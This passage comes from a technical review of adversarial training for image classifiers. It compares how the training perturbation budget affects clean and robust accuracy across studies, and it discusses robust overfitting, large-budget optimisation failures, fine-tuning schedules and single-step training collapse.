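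Under FGSM, the matched network (the one trained at the test budget) is the best at every test budget for both architectures. Under AutoAttack, each architecture has one exception. The ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 beats the matched one at 4/255 (56.97 against 56.07 percent), and the WideResNet trained at 4/255 beats the matched one at 2/255 (79.14 against 77.53 percent). But switching from PGD to AutoAttack does not consistently favour larger training budgets. At 4/255, the WideResNet trained at 8/255 is half a point behind the matched network under PGD and 2.2 points behind under AutoAttack.

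Hou and Liu's AutoAttack figures call for some caution because they are much lower than those from a very similar experiment. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for the same 200 epochs and with the same learning-rate cuts. The two networks are about equally robust against PGD. Against AutoAttack, Liu, Wang and colleagues' network kept 41.62 percent accuracy at 8/255 and 65.18 percent at 4/255, while Hou and Liu's kept 31.29 and 56.97 percent.

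One known difference is weight decay, which Hou and Liu set 25 times lower. Weak weight decay lets a network's weights grow large and its predictions become extremely confident, which can make PGD fail. That would explain why PGD overestimated these networks' robustness, but nobody has tested this explanation on them. The asymmetry appears under all three attacks, so it does not depend on whether the explanation is correct.

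### Training above the test budget

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every whole-number budget from 0 to 12 (in units of 1/255) and tested all thirteen networks with PGD-20. Up to a test budget of 10, the best network was always one trained at a larger budget than the attack used. The best training budget was 2 for attacks of 1, 4 for attacks of 2, 5 for attacks of 3, 8 for attacks of 4, and 9 for attacks of 5.

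The table shows seven of their thirteen networks. All budgets are in units of 1/255, and the highest accuracy in each attacked column is in bold.

| Training budget | Clean | Test at 2 | Test at 4 | Test at 6 | Test at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.25 | 71.84 | 41.50 | 19.10 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 88.79 | 77.85 | 56.39 | 35.31 | 19.37 |
| 4 | 88.09 | **79.08** | 65.46 | 50.31 | 36.20 |
| 6 | 86.35 | 77.77 | 67.82 | 55.59 | 44.29 |
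| 8 | 84.63 | 76.69 | **68.50** | 58.60 | 48.77 |
| 10 | 83.32 | 74.13 | 66.88 | **59.12** | 51.08 |
| 12 | 83.50 | 71.01 | 65.20 | 58.97 | **52.53** |

The advantage over the matched network is 1.2 points at a test budget of 2, 3.0 points at 4, and 3.8 points at 8. These gaps are much larger than those in the exceptions Hou and Liu found.

The best training budget is less certain. For attacks of 6/255, it is 11/255 in the paper's text, 9/255 in an appendix and, by a slight margin, 10/255 in the full table. The networks trained at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12/255 are within about half a point of each other, too close to identify the best budget. For attacks of 8/255 and above, the best ResNet-18 was trained at 12/255, the largest budget tried, so a still larger budget might have done better. With WideResNet-28-10, accuracy did peak within the tested range. Against attacks of 8/255, training at 8,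 10 and 12/255 gave 53.72, 55.81 and 54.67 percent.

Sridhar and colleagues recommend what they call overdesigning. The defender picks an attack size, trains networks at increasing budgets until the validation error starts to rise, and keeps the last network before the rise. This requires several full rounds of adversarial training, and the resulting network suits only the chosen attack size. The ResNet-18 trained at 12/255 was the best against attacks of 8/255, but against attacks of 2/255 it was eight points worse than the one trained at 4/255.

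Overdesigning also lowers accuracy on image corruptions that fall outside any norm-bounded threat model. The same networks were tested on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test images with added noise, weather effects and other common corruptions. Average accuracy peaked at 81.97 percent for the ResNet-18 trained at 2/255, then fell steadily to 75.46 percent at 8/255 and 69.37 percent at 12/255. A defender who expects fog and camera noise more often than deliberate attacks would therefore prefer a small training budget.

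### Why the two grids disagree

The spacing of the budgets is not the main cause of the disagreement. Even among only the networks that Sridhar and colleagues trained at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, the best one against attacks of 1, 2 and 4/255 was always trained at twice the attack budget. Coarse spacing may still hide a small benefit from training above the test budget in Hou and Liu's results. They trained no network at 3/255, and one might have beaten the matched network against attacks of 2/255, because the network trained at 4/255 came within 0.7 points of the matched one.

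Attack strength does not explain the disagreement either, since both groups used PGD-20 and switching to AutoAttack barely changed the diagonal in the ResNet-18 grid.

The length of training is a more promising explanation. Sridhar and colleagues first cut the learning rate at epoch 75, and for ResNet-18 they list epoch 76 as the best checkpoint. Hou and Liu trained for 200 epochs, with cuts at epochs 100 and 150, and mention no early stopping. Their matched networks did better than the networks stopped early at small budgets and worse at large ones. Their robust accuracy was 86.80 percent against 84.57 percent at 1/255, and 79.28 against 77.85 at 2/255. The two were level at 4/255, and at 8/255 the networks trained longer had 43.10 percent against 48.77.

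Robust overfitting would produce this pattern if it did more harm at larger budgets. Liu and colleagues trained and tested networks at the same budget and found that robust accuracy fell between its peak and the end of training by 6.1 points at 6/255 and by 7.6 to 7.9 points at 8, 10 and 12/255. Stopping just after the first learning-rate cut protects large-budget networks from this fall but may leave small-budget networks undertrained. Clean accuracy fits this account. At a training budget of 1/255, it was 93.09 percent after long training and only 88.25 percent after early stopping, whereas at 8/255 the two figures differed by no more than 0.6 points.

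Early stopping would therefore raise the best training budget by weakening the networks trained at small budgets. It also makes large budgets seem to reduce clean accuracy less than they do. Sridhar and colleagues were surprised that the largest training budget was not always the best, given that their networks had similar clean accuracies. But their network with ordinary training ran for only 50 epochs, so it never reached the first learning-rate cut. Its clean accuracy was 85.58 percent, almost ten points below that of its counterpart in the other grid.

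The two groups also used different batch sizes, and comparing networks across papers can only suggest a cause. Undertraining at small budgets cannot be the full explanation, because against attacks of 4/255, the early-stopped network trained at 8/255 reached 68.50 percent, three points above the matched network from either group. Experiments that change only the training budget are a better test of whether the extra budget itself helps.

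### Raising only the training budget

Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, which are 1.1 and 1.2 times the usual budget, and tested it at 8/255 with a combination of strong attacks that included part of AutoAttack. They saved each network when its robust accuracy on separate validation images was highest, which avoids the problem of stopping every network at the same epoch. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80 percent with training at 8/255 to 51.65 percent at 8.8/255 and 51.81 percent at 9.6/255. The one-point gain at 9.6/255 is about four times the variation between repeated runs of the network trained at 8/255.

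Clean accuracy fell from 84.85 to 82.13 percent, then rose to 83.60 percent. It varied by 1.2 points between runs, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how much clean accuracy was lost in gaining the extra robustness.

With 500,000 additional unlabelled images for training, the benefit of a larger training budget almost disappeared. Robust accuracy rose from 58.41 to 58.77 percent, not much more than the variation between runs, while clean accuracy fell steadily from 90.93 to 89.39 percent. A larger training budget may thus partly make up for a shortage of data.

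Gowal and colleagues treat the training budget as another way to trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, like the weight β in TRADES. When trained at the usual budget of 8/255, TRADES had 51.91 percent robust and 82.74 percent clean accuracy, close to the results of adversarial training at 9.6/255. Training TRADES at larger budgets did not bring similar gains, possibly because β had already set the balance. It is therefore risky to apply a rule such as "train 20 percent above the test budget" to a different training method.

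Liu and colleagues raised the training budget further. They trained ResNet-18 three times at each of 8, 10 and 12/255 and attacked all the networks at 8/255. The figures below are for ordinary adversarial training.

| Training budget | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.80 | 45.16 | 41.62 |
| 10/255 | 82.32 | 46.98 | 43.17 |
| 12/255 | 79.55 | 48.99 | 44.48 |

The rise under AutoAttack is far larger than the spread between the three runs, which was at most 0.25 points. As the training budget increased from 8/255 to 12/255, clean accuracy fell by nearly two points for each point of robust accuracy gained. Models trained with three other methods in the same study also became more robust to attacks of 8/255 with each increase in the training budget.

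These networks had trained to the end of the schedule, after robust overfitting had set in, and early stopping would have been a better remedy than a larger training budget. At its peak during training, the network trained at 8/255 had 52.91 percent accuracy against ten-step PGD. That is 7.8 points above its final accuracy and 3.9 points above the final accuracy of the network trained at 12/255. Raising the training budget without early stopping may recover part of the robust accuracy lost to overfitting, but with a large loss of clean accuracy.

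Changing the training objective can also improve robustness with less loss of clean accuracy than raising the budget. Liu and colleagues propose a method that gives more weight to training images with high loss. When trained at 8/255, it reached 44.06 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.34 percent on clean images. It nearly matched the robustness of ordinary adversarial training at 12/255, and its clean accuracy was almost four points higher.

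Other researchers have proposed strengthening the training attack to stop overfitting. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, describe ReBAT, a method that treats adversarial training as a contest between the trainer and the attacker. It restores the balance by limiting the trainer's capacity or by strengthening the attack, and a larger budget is one way to strengthen an attack.

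### A theorem about larger training budgets

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to train above the test budget. They start from Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary may shift the whole distribution of training data instead of perturbing each image within a fixed ball. In the version they use for experiments, ε limits the average distance the images move, so one image may move further than ε if others move less. They then let the adversary reweight the shifted data, up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of γ, because a finite training set never matches the true distribution exactly.

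Let D be the true distribution and Dₙ a training set of n examples. Let 𝓛 with subscripts ε and γ be the highest average loss that this adversary can cause on the training set. For any extra budget σ greater than zero, the theorem gives

$$\Pr\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\max_{d(z,z')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,z') \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon+\sigma,\gamma}(\theta,D_n)\ \text{ for all } \theta\,\Big] \;\ge\; 1-e^{-\gamma n}\left(\frac{4}{\delta}\right)^{m(\delta)}.$$

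Here δ equals σ divided by one plus the diameter of the input space (when ε limits the average distance), and m(δ) is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs. The left-hand term inside the brackets is the loss on new data under attacks of size ε, and the right-hand term is the worst-case training loss at the larger budget ε + σ. With σ = 2/255, for instance, a low worst-case training loss at 10/255 would guarantee a low test loss at 8/255. A smaller σ requires more and smaller balls, which weakens the guarantee unless the training set grows.

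Liu and colleagues conclude that robustness at ε on test data typically requires training at a larger budget, but the theorem shows only that a low training loss at the larger budget is sufficient for a low test loss at ε. A network trained at exactly ε could have an equally low test loss without that guarantee.

The guarantee is also vacuous for a dataset like CIFAR-10. With n = 50,000 training images, the default γ of 0.1, σ = 2/255, and an L∞ diameter of 1, δ is 1/255. The probability bound is then above zero only if m(δ) × ln(1,020) is less than 5,000, so m(δ), the number of balls, must be below about 720. Two images can share a ball of radius 1/255 only if they differ by at most 2/255 at every pixel. Hardly any of the training images are that similar, so covering them takes tens of thousands of balls.

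Liu and colleagues argue that the condition is milder in practice because CIFAR-10 images vary along only about 26 independent dimensions instead of 3,072. Fewer dimensions reduce the number of balls, but not below the number needed to cover the training images. The case for training above 8/255 therefore rests on the measured accuracies, not on this bound.

### Evidence from text

All the image grids above use L∞ attacks on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so they give no basis for choosing how far the training budget should exceed the test budget for L2 attacks or for full-size ImageNet photographs.

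Hou and Liu made one grid outside vision, and its diagonal is much weaker. They trained a classifier based on BERT, a language model, to sort news articles from the AG News collection. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar ones. The budget, which ranged from 0 to 0.9, limits how far a replacement may be from the original word in the model's numerical representation of words.

The matched classifier, trained at the same budget as the attack, was the best only at 0.9, the largest budget in the grid. Against attacks of 0.1, the classifier trained at 0.5 led with 87.1 percent, compared with 82.5 for the matched one. From 0.3 upwards, the classifier trained at 0.9 was always ahead. At 0.5, for example, it reached 33.9 percent, compared with 29.6 for the matched one. Its accuracy on unaltered articles was 93.1 percent, only slightly below the 94.2 percent after ordinary training.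 In this case, a defender would have lost very little by training at the largest budget. These results come from a single dataset, and the budget limits each word separately, so the numbers cannot be compared with those for L∞.

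## What goes wrong when training at large budgets

A network that withstands large perturbations also withstands every smaller one, so a single successful training run at a very large budget would cover the smaller budgets too. The CIFAR-10 results above stop at a training budget of 12/255, which lowered clean accuracy by a few points. At larger budgets, training can fail outright or produce a network less robust than one trained at 8/255, even against large attacks.

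### MNIST training that never starts

In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained Mądry's MNIST network at ten L∞ budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. They attacked each retrained network with PGD at its own training budget and scaled the step size so that 40 steps could always cross the whole ball.

| Training and test budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
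|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.38 | 99.00 | 98.16 | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.53 | 92.65 | 91.14 | 11.35 | 11.35 |

The network trained at 0.4 did not learn to tell the digits apart. Its accuracy was 11.35 percent with and without an attack, and 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are ones, so it almost certainly classified every image as a 1. Networks trained at larger budgets had the same accuracy, except the one trained at 0.7, whose 10.28 percent matches the share of sevens.

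Failure at 0.5 and above is unavoidable, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey. At 0.4 the digits are still learnable, since Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, produced a network with 90 percent accuracy against PGD at that budget. Sharma and Chen had thought the failure at 0.4 understandable too, because the distortion is plainly visible.

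Shaeiri and colleagues first reproduced the failure with their own network. At budgets above about 0.35, the loss stayed high even on the training images, which rules out poor generalisation as the cause. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or PGD settings made little difference. Starting from a network trained at 0.3 and continuing at 0.4 for only five epochs (passes through the training data) did help. Starting from a network trained on clean images did not work. Alternatively, they started at zero and raised the budget by 0.01 per epoch, stopping when the training loss jumped.

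The extended network had 98 percent clean accuracy, 94 percent under attack at 0.3 and 90 percent at 0.4. The gradual schedule raised accuracy by one point at both attack budgets. A network trained only at 0.3 had the same clean accuracy, but 91 percent at 0.3 and 15 percent at 0.4. On MNIST, training at the larger budget did not measurably reduce clean accuracy or accuracy at 0.3 once the network began to learn.

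Training at large budgets hurt performance badly on CIFAR-10. Shaeiri and colleagues used ResNet-50, which is deeper than ResNet-18, and tested it with a 200-step PGD attack.

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Extending training to 16/255 raised accuracy by 14 points at that budget and lowered it by 12 on clean images. Extending it to 32/255 produced a network that was worse than the 16/255 one everywhere except at 32/255, where it gained six points. Gradual schedules also worked poorly on CIFAR-10, giving either low robust accuracy or overfitting.

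Shaeiri and colleagues also extended an MNIST network's training to an epsilon of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. The network appeared to reach 80 percent accuracy against the PGD attack used in training. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps cut this to 30 percent, and a version that followed the gradient instead of its sign cut it to between 14 and 20 percent. The same attacks hardly affected the network trained at 0.4. The 0.5 network had learned to defeat a coarse attack, so a falling training loss at a large budget does not prove that a network is robust.

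### Why large budgets are hard to optimise

A classifier with a single weight is enough to show how a large budget can stop training. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, consider one input, x = 1, and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attack, making θ more negative always lowers the loss. An attacker with budget ε moves x to 1 − ε if θ is negative and to 1 + ε if θ is positive, so the loss becomes

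$$L_\varepsilon(\theta)=\begin{cases}\log\left(1+e^{(1-\varepsilon)\theta}\right) & \theta<0,\\[2pt] \log\left(1+e^{(1+\varepsilon)\theta}\right) & \theta\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

At ε = 0.6, a negative θ still lowers the loss, but the slope just below zero is 0.2 instead of 0.5. At ε = 1.2, the factor 1 − ε is negative, and the loss rises in both directions from θ = 0. The best weight is then zero, so the classifier ignores its input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to linear classifiers with any number of classes once the budget is large enough.

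The proof does not cover deep networks, but they usually start from small random weights, close to the origin, and their early training shows a similar pattern. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255 and tracked the first 2,000 weight updates. At larger budgets the gradients were smaller, the weights moved less, and the training error fell more slowly. A narrow network can get stuck permanently if every unit in one layer outputs zero for every image, because no gradient passes back through that layer.

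The one-weight example also has a kink. At θ = 0, the attacker switches from one end of the ball to the other, and the slope jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2, a jump of exactly ε. For general networks with a smooth loss, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues give the bound

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x},$$

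where the two constants on the right measure how fast the gradient can change with the weights and with the input. The last term does not shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other. A tiny update can therefore change the worst-case perturbation, and with it the direction of the next update. In the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, gradients were larger at larger budgets, which suggests that the network was still bouncing around instead of settling.

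Liu, Salzmann and colleagues recommend a warm-up, in which the budget rises from zero to its target early in training. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4 and LeNet, a small network, this worked across a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did. The constant budget sometimes worked too, reaching 91.4 percent accuracy against PGD in their main comparison, compared with 93.3 percent for a linear warm-up. The limit near 0.35 therefore depends on the network and training settings.

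Those PGD figures are also too high. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy was 80.4 percent after training with the constant budget and 83.0 percent after training with the warm-up. The warm-up helped less at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, where training rarely stalls. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy against a 100-step attack from 42.7 to 44.3 percent and left clean accuracy unchanged.

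### Raising the budget during fine-tuning

Training can stall at much smaller budgets when it starts from a non-robust pretrained network. Developers often take a public network pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset, but few of these public networks are robust. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training to fine-tune six non-robust networks on five datasets: aircraft, cars, birds, dog breeds and the varied objects of Caltech256.

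With a fixed budget of 4/255, the networks were slow to start learning the new task. During 50 epochs of training, validation accuracy first passed 5 percent around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final clean accuracy.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore let the network learn the task before asking it to be robust. For a target budget ε_g, the budget at epoch t is

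$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1,\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2,\\[4pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2,\end{cases}$$

with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. If the target is 8/255, the network trains on clean images until epoch 12, faces attacks of 3.2/255 at epoch 22, and reaches the full budget at epoch 37. They took both values from the case that had gone worst, a network called Swin on the aircraft images. Ordinary fine-tuning needed 11 epochs to get most of the way there, and the average delay at a fixed budget was about 37.

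They also proposed a score, expected robustness, which averages a network's accuracy over all budgets up to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} A_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

This equals the network's accuracy against an attacker whose budget is drawn at random between zero and ε_g. In the table of results for Swin, "Full" is accuracy against an attack at the target budget, and "Expected" is expected robustness.

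| Dataset | Target | Fixed: clean | Full | Expected | Scheduled: clean | Full | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4/255 | 7.70 | 4.80 | 6.11 | 73.80 | 32.00 | 53.75 |
| Aircraft | 8/255 | 4.20 | 2.70 | 3.47 | 69.20 | 22.40 | 45.12 |
| Caltech | 4/255 | 79.97 | 57.16 | 69.19 | 85.43 | 56.39 | 72.04 |
| Caltech | 8/255 | 68.87 | 38.10 | 53.40 | 80.27 | 38.67 | 60.26 |
| Dogs | 4/255 | 61.89 | 26.89 | 44.17 | 72.70 | 24.32 | 48.50 |
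| Dogs | 8/255 | 46.05 | 11.08 | 26.69 | 60.49 | 8.73 | 31.14 |

On aircraft, where training at a fixed budget had produced a useless network, the schedule produced a moderately good one. On dogs, where the fixed budget had not failed, the schedule raised clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points and lowered accuracy at the full budget by two or three. Scheduling improved clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and dataset, at both targets. At the full budget of 4/255, the fixed budget still gave higher accuracy in nine of the 30.

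A high expected robustness can therefore come from good accuracy on clean and lightly perturbed images. The score also depends on the chosen target. The hypothetical model A from the first section is accurate on 90 percent of inputs up to 3/255 and on none beyond. It scores 67.5 percent for a target of 4/255 but about 34 percent for 8/255. Model B scores 60 percent for both, so it ranks below A at the smaller target and above A at the larger one.

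The budget has to rise gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched straight from clean images to the full budget, accuracy usually dropped back to its starting level and stayed there. This fits Shaeiri's finding that starting from a cleanly trained network doesn't help at a large budget. Starting from a robust network removes most of the difficulty. A robustly pretrained Swin, fine-tuned on aircraft at a fixed 4/255, reached 74.0 percent clean accuracy and 56.5 percent at the full budget, far more robust than anything the schedule achieved from an ordinary Swin. Using the schedule on the robust network instead lowered accuracy at the full budget to 49.9 percent.

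### Perturbed images that resemble another class

Even a perfect optimiser would face a problem if the attack changed what the picture shows. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 frog in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022). At 8/255, the attacked image still looks like a frog. At 16/255, it looks partly like a deer, yet adversarial training still requires the network to label it "frog" while labelling similar-looking images of real deer "deer".

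As a network becomes more robust during adversarial training, more of the large attacks it trains on have doubtful labels. These attacks are computed from the network's own gradient. An ordinary network's gradient mostly looks like noise to a person, and so does a perturbation that follows it. A robust network's gradient tends to follow visible features, so a large attack on an image of one animal adds parts of another.

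Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and 16/255 with four existing methods. AWP extends TRADES by perturbing the network's weights as well as the images, and FAT stops each training attack soon after it succeeds. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack.

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
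| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 | 25.07 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 | 29.47 |

Ordinary adversarial training at 16/255 raised accuracy against GAMA at that budget by 11 points, but it lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and made the model slightly less robust at 8/255. Training at 16/255 made TRADES and AWP less robust at both budgets.

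Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to conflicting labels. Their remedy, oracle-aligned adversarial training, is named after an imagined oracle that labels each image as a person would. They train with a maximum budget of 16/255.

1. Attack at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raise the budget steadily to 16/255 by the last epoch.
2. While the budget is below 12/255, train much as in TRADES: keep the prediction on the attacked image close to the prediction on the clean one.
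3. From 12/255 on, alternate between two kinds of attack. On even-numbered batches, generate an attack at a reference budget of at least 16/255, where it may look like another class, and shrink it to the current budget. As the target for the shrunken image, use a mixture of the predictions on the clean image and on the full-size attack.
4. On odd-numbered batches, look for an attack that raises the loss without changing how the image looks. The attack maximises the classification loss minus a multiple of LPIPS, a measure of visual difference computed from a network's internal activations. Train the network to give the same prediction as on the clean image.

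Suppose the network gives a clean image a 90 percent chance of being a frog and a 5 percent chance of being a deer, and gives the same image after a large attack chances of 20 and 70 percent. With a weight of 0.8 on the clean prediction and 0.2 on the attacked one, the target in step 3 is 76 percent frog and 18 percent deer. This target lets the network assign a lower probability to frog when the attack has made the image look somewhat like a deer.

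Step 4 depends on a good measure of visual difference. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS separated attacks that change the apparent class from those that preserve it when computed with a robust network, but not with an ordinary one. During training they compute LPIPS with a running average of the network's own weights, so they don't need a second network.

The resulting ResNet-18 had 80.24 percent clean accuracy, 50.88 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 29.56 percent at 16/255 under two gradient-free attacks, which tend to preserve the apparent class. At its best settings, AWP had 80.47, 49.87 and 27.20 percent respectively. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, the gain over AWP at 16/255 grew to 4.4 points. Addepalli and colleagues also retested Shaeiri's method of extending a network from 8/255 to 16/255. At about 80 percent clean accuracy, it beat ordinary adversarial training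 by less than a point at 8/255 and did no better at 16/255.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained a version of their method without the mixed targets and the LPIPS term, so that every attacked image kept its original label. Clean accuracy fell from 80.24 to 77.16 percent and accuracy against GAMA at 8/255 fell from 51.40 to 50.49 percent, but accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 rose from 22.73 to 24.93 percent. This version is still 5.5 points better on clean images than AWP trained at 16/255, and almost ten points better against GAMA at 8/255. Most of the improvement over AWP at the large budget therefore seems to come from the rest of the recipe, which includes the rising budget, weight averaging and stronger data augmentation. Conflicting labels account for a smaller part of the damage, at least at 16/255.

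The budget at which a label becomes doubtful also varies between images. In the examples that Addepalli and colleagues show, low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. A single training budget can therefore be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

### How single-step training collapses

FGSM's single step finds the worst perturbation in an L∞ ball if the loss is linear in the input. The loss is nearly linear over short distances, but it can curve more over the distances a larger budget allows. The network can then lower its training loss by being correct at the point where the step lands but wrong at points between there and the original input.

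Suppose a network is trained at 8/255, and its loss along the attack direction is 0.2 at the clean image, 4 at a distance of 3/255, and 0.1 at 8/255. FGSM jumps to 8/255, where the loss is lower than on the clean image. PGD moves in steps of 2/255 and finds the peak. FGSM training never evaluates the loss at the peak, so it doesn't train the network to remove it.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, observed this in real networks by attacking a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting". It is consistent with the rule that robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because FGSM tests only one point in the ball. Just before the collapse, they saw the decision boundary begin to wrap around the clean image and the attacked one.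 Soon afterwards, the network misclassified the region between the two.

Clean accuracy does not show whether training at a large budget has failed. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) trained a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested each network with AutoAttack at its own training budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

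| Budget | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.59 / 65.99 | 88.55 / 65.65 | 88.36 / 66.06 |
| 6/255 | 85.17 / 54.00 | 85.23 / 53.99 | 84.56 / 53.94 |
| 8/255 | 86.62 / 0.00 | 81.69 / 44.11 | 80.36 / 44.36 |
| 12/255 | 78.51 / 0.00 | 73.46 / 28.66 | 71.03 / 30.45 |
| 16/255 | 75.88 / 0.00 | 61.66 / 18.40 | 62.86 / 19.00 |

Up to 6/255, plain FGSM training does as well as the other two methods. At 8/255 it loses its robustness, and its clean accuracy is higher than at 6/255 because the network no longer gives up clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. The budget at which FGSM fails depends on the network and the data. With VGG-16, an older architecture, it still worked at 8/255 but failed at 10/255. On ImageNet it failed at 6/255, with 48.55 percent clean accuracy and 0.08 percent accuracy against PGD.

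GradAlign prevents the collapse by penalising differences between the gradients at nearby points, which keeps the loss close to linear but takes about three times as much compute as FGSM training. De Jorge and colleagues propose N-FGSM, which adds random noise of up to 2ε to every pixel, computes the gradient at the noisy image, and takes a full step of ε from that image. It does not clip the result back to within ε of the original image, so at a nominal budget of 8/255 a pixel can move by up to 24/255. After training with this noise, the loss surface stays smooth, and a single step remains a useful attack.

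An older method, RS-FGSM, also starts from random noise, but it keeps the noise within ε and clips the final perturbation to the ε-ball, which often removes part of the gradient step. RS-FGSM can prevent collapse at 8/255, but not much beyond that.

### What a larger training budget does to single-step methods

To see whether the older methods would also benefit from larger perturbations, de Jorge and colleagues trained them at 8, 12 and 16/255 and tested every network at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts. They averaged the results over three training runs.

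| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free adversarial training | 46.03 | 32.40 | 0.00 |
| MultiGrad | 47.29 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| ZeroGrad | 47.08 | 46.43 | 45.63 |
| GradAlign | 48.14 | 50.60 | 46.67 |
| N-FGSM | 48.12 | 50.23 | 46.46 |

Raising RS-FGSM's training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 cut its accuracy against attacks of 8/255 from 46 percent to zero. Free adversarial training, which uses each gradient both to attack the image and to update the weights, averaged 32.40 percent when trained at 12/255, with a standard deviation of 22.91 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. MultiGrad, which combines gradients from several random points, collapsed at 16/255 but not at 12/255.

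GradAlign and N-FGSM did not collapse. Training with them at 12/255 raised robustness to 8/255 attacks by about two points but lowered clean accuracy by about nine. Raising the training budget from 12/255 to 16/255 then reduced robustness by more than the two points gained. Ordinary adversarial training also lost robustness at 8/255 when Addepalli's group raised its training budget to 16/255. For attacks of 8/255, then, the benefit that Sridhar's group and others found from training above the test budget is gone by the time the training budget reaches twice the test budget.

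Using more attack steps in training reduces the risk of collapse but does not eliminate it. De Jorge and colleagues found that training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets, while training with ten-step PGD did not. Shaeiri's MNIST network at 0.5 looks like a related case, since it resisted the coarse PGD used in training but failed against a finer version.

Teymourian and colleagues try to detect the problem before it happens. Single-step training already computes gradients twice for each batch, first to build the attack and then, at the attacked image, to update the weights. If the loss is nearly linear, the input gradients from these two steps point the same way. Their warning measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between these input gradients, and it adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches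 before accuracy against FGSM and accuracy against PGD visibly separated.

Their training method, SORA, uses similar information to set the step length. It tracks the ratio v of the slope of the loss at the attacked image to the slope at the starting point, both measured along the attack direction. If the slope falls linearly to v times its starting value over a step of length α₀, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at a distance of α₀/(1 − v). This distance is 10α₀ when v = 0.9 and 2α₀ when v = 0.5. SORA uses it, up to a fixed maximum, as the longest step for the next batch, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that length. A sharply curved loss leads to shorter steps, and the random lengths stop the network from learning to defend only a single point. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA avoided collapse on all the datasets and architectures they tried, using the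 same settings for each.

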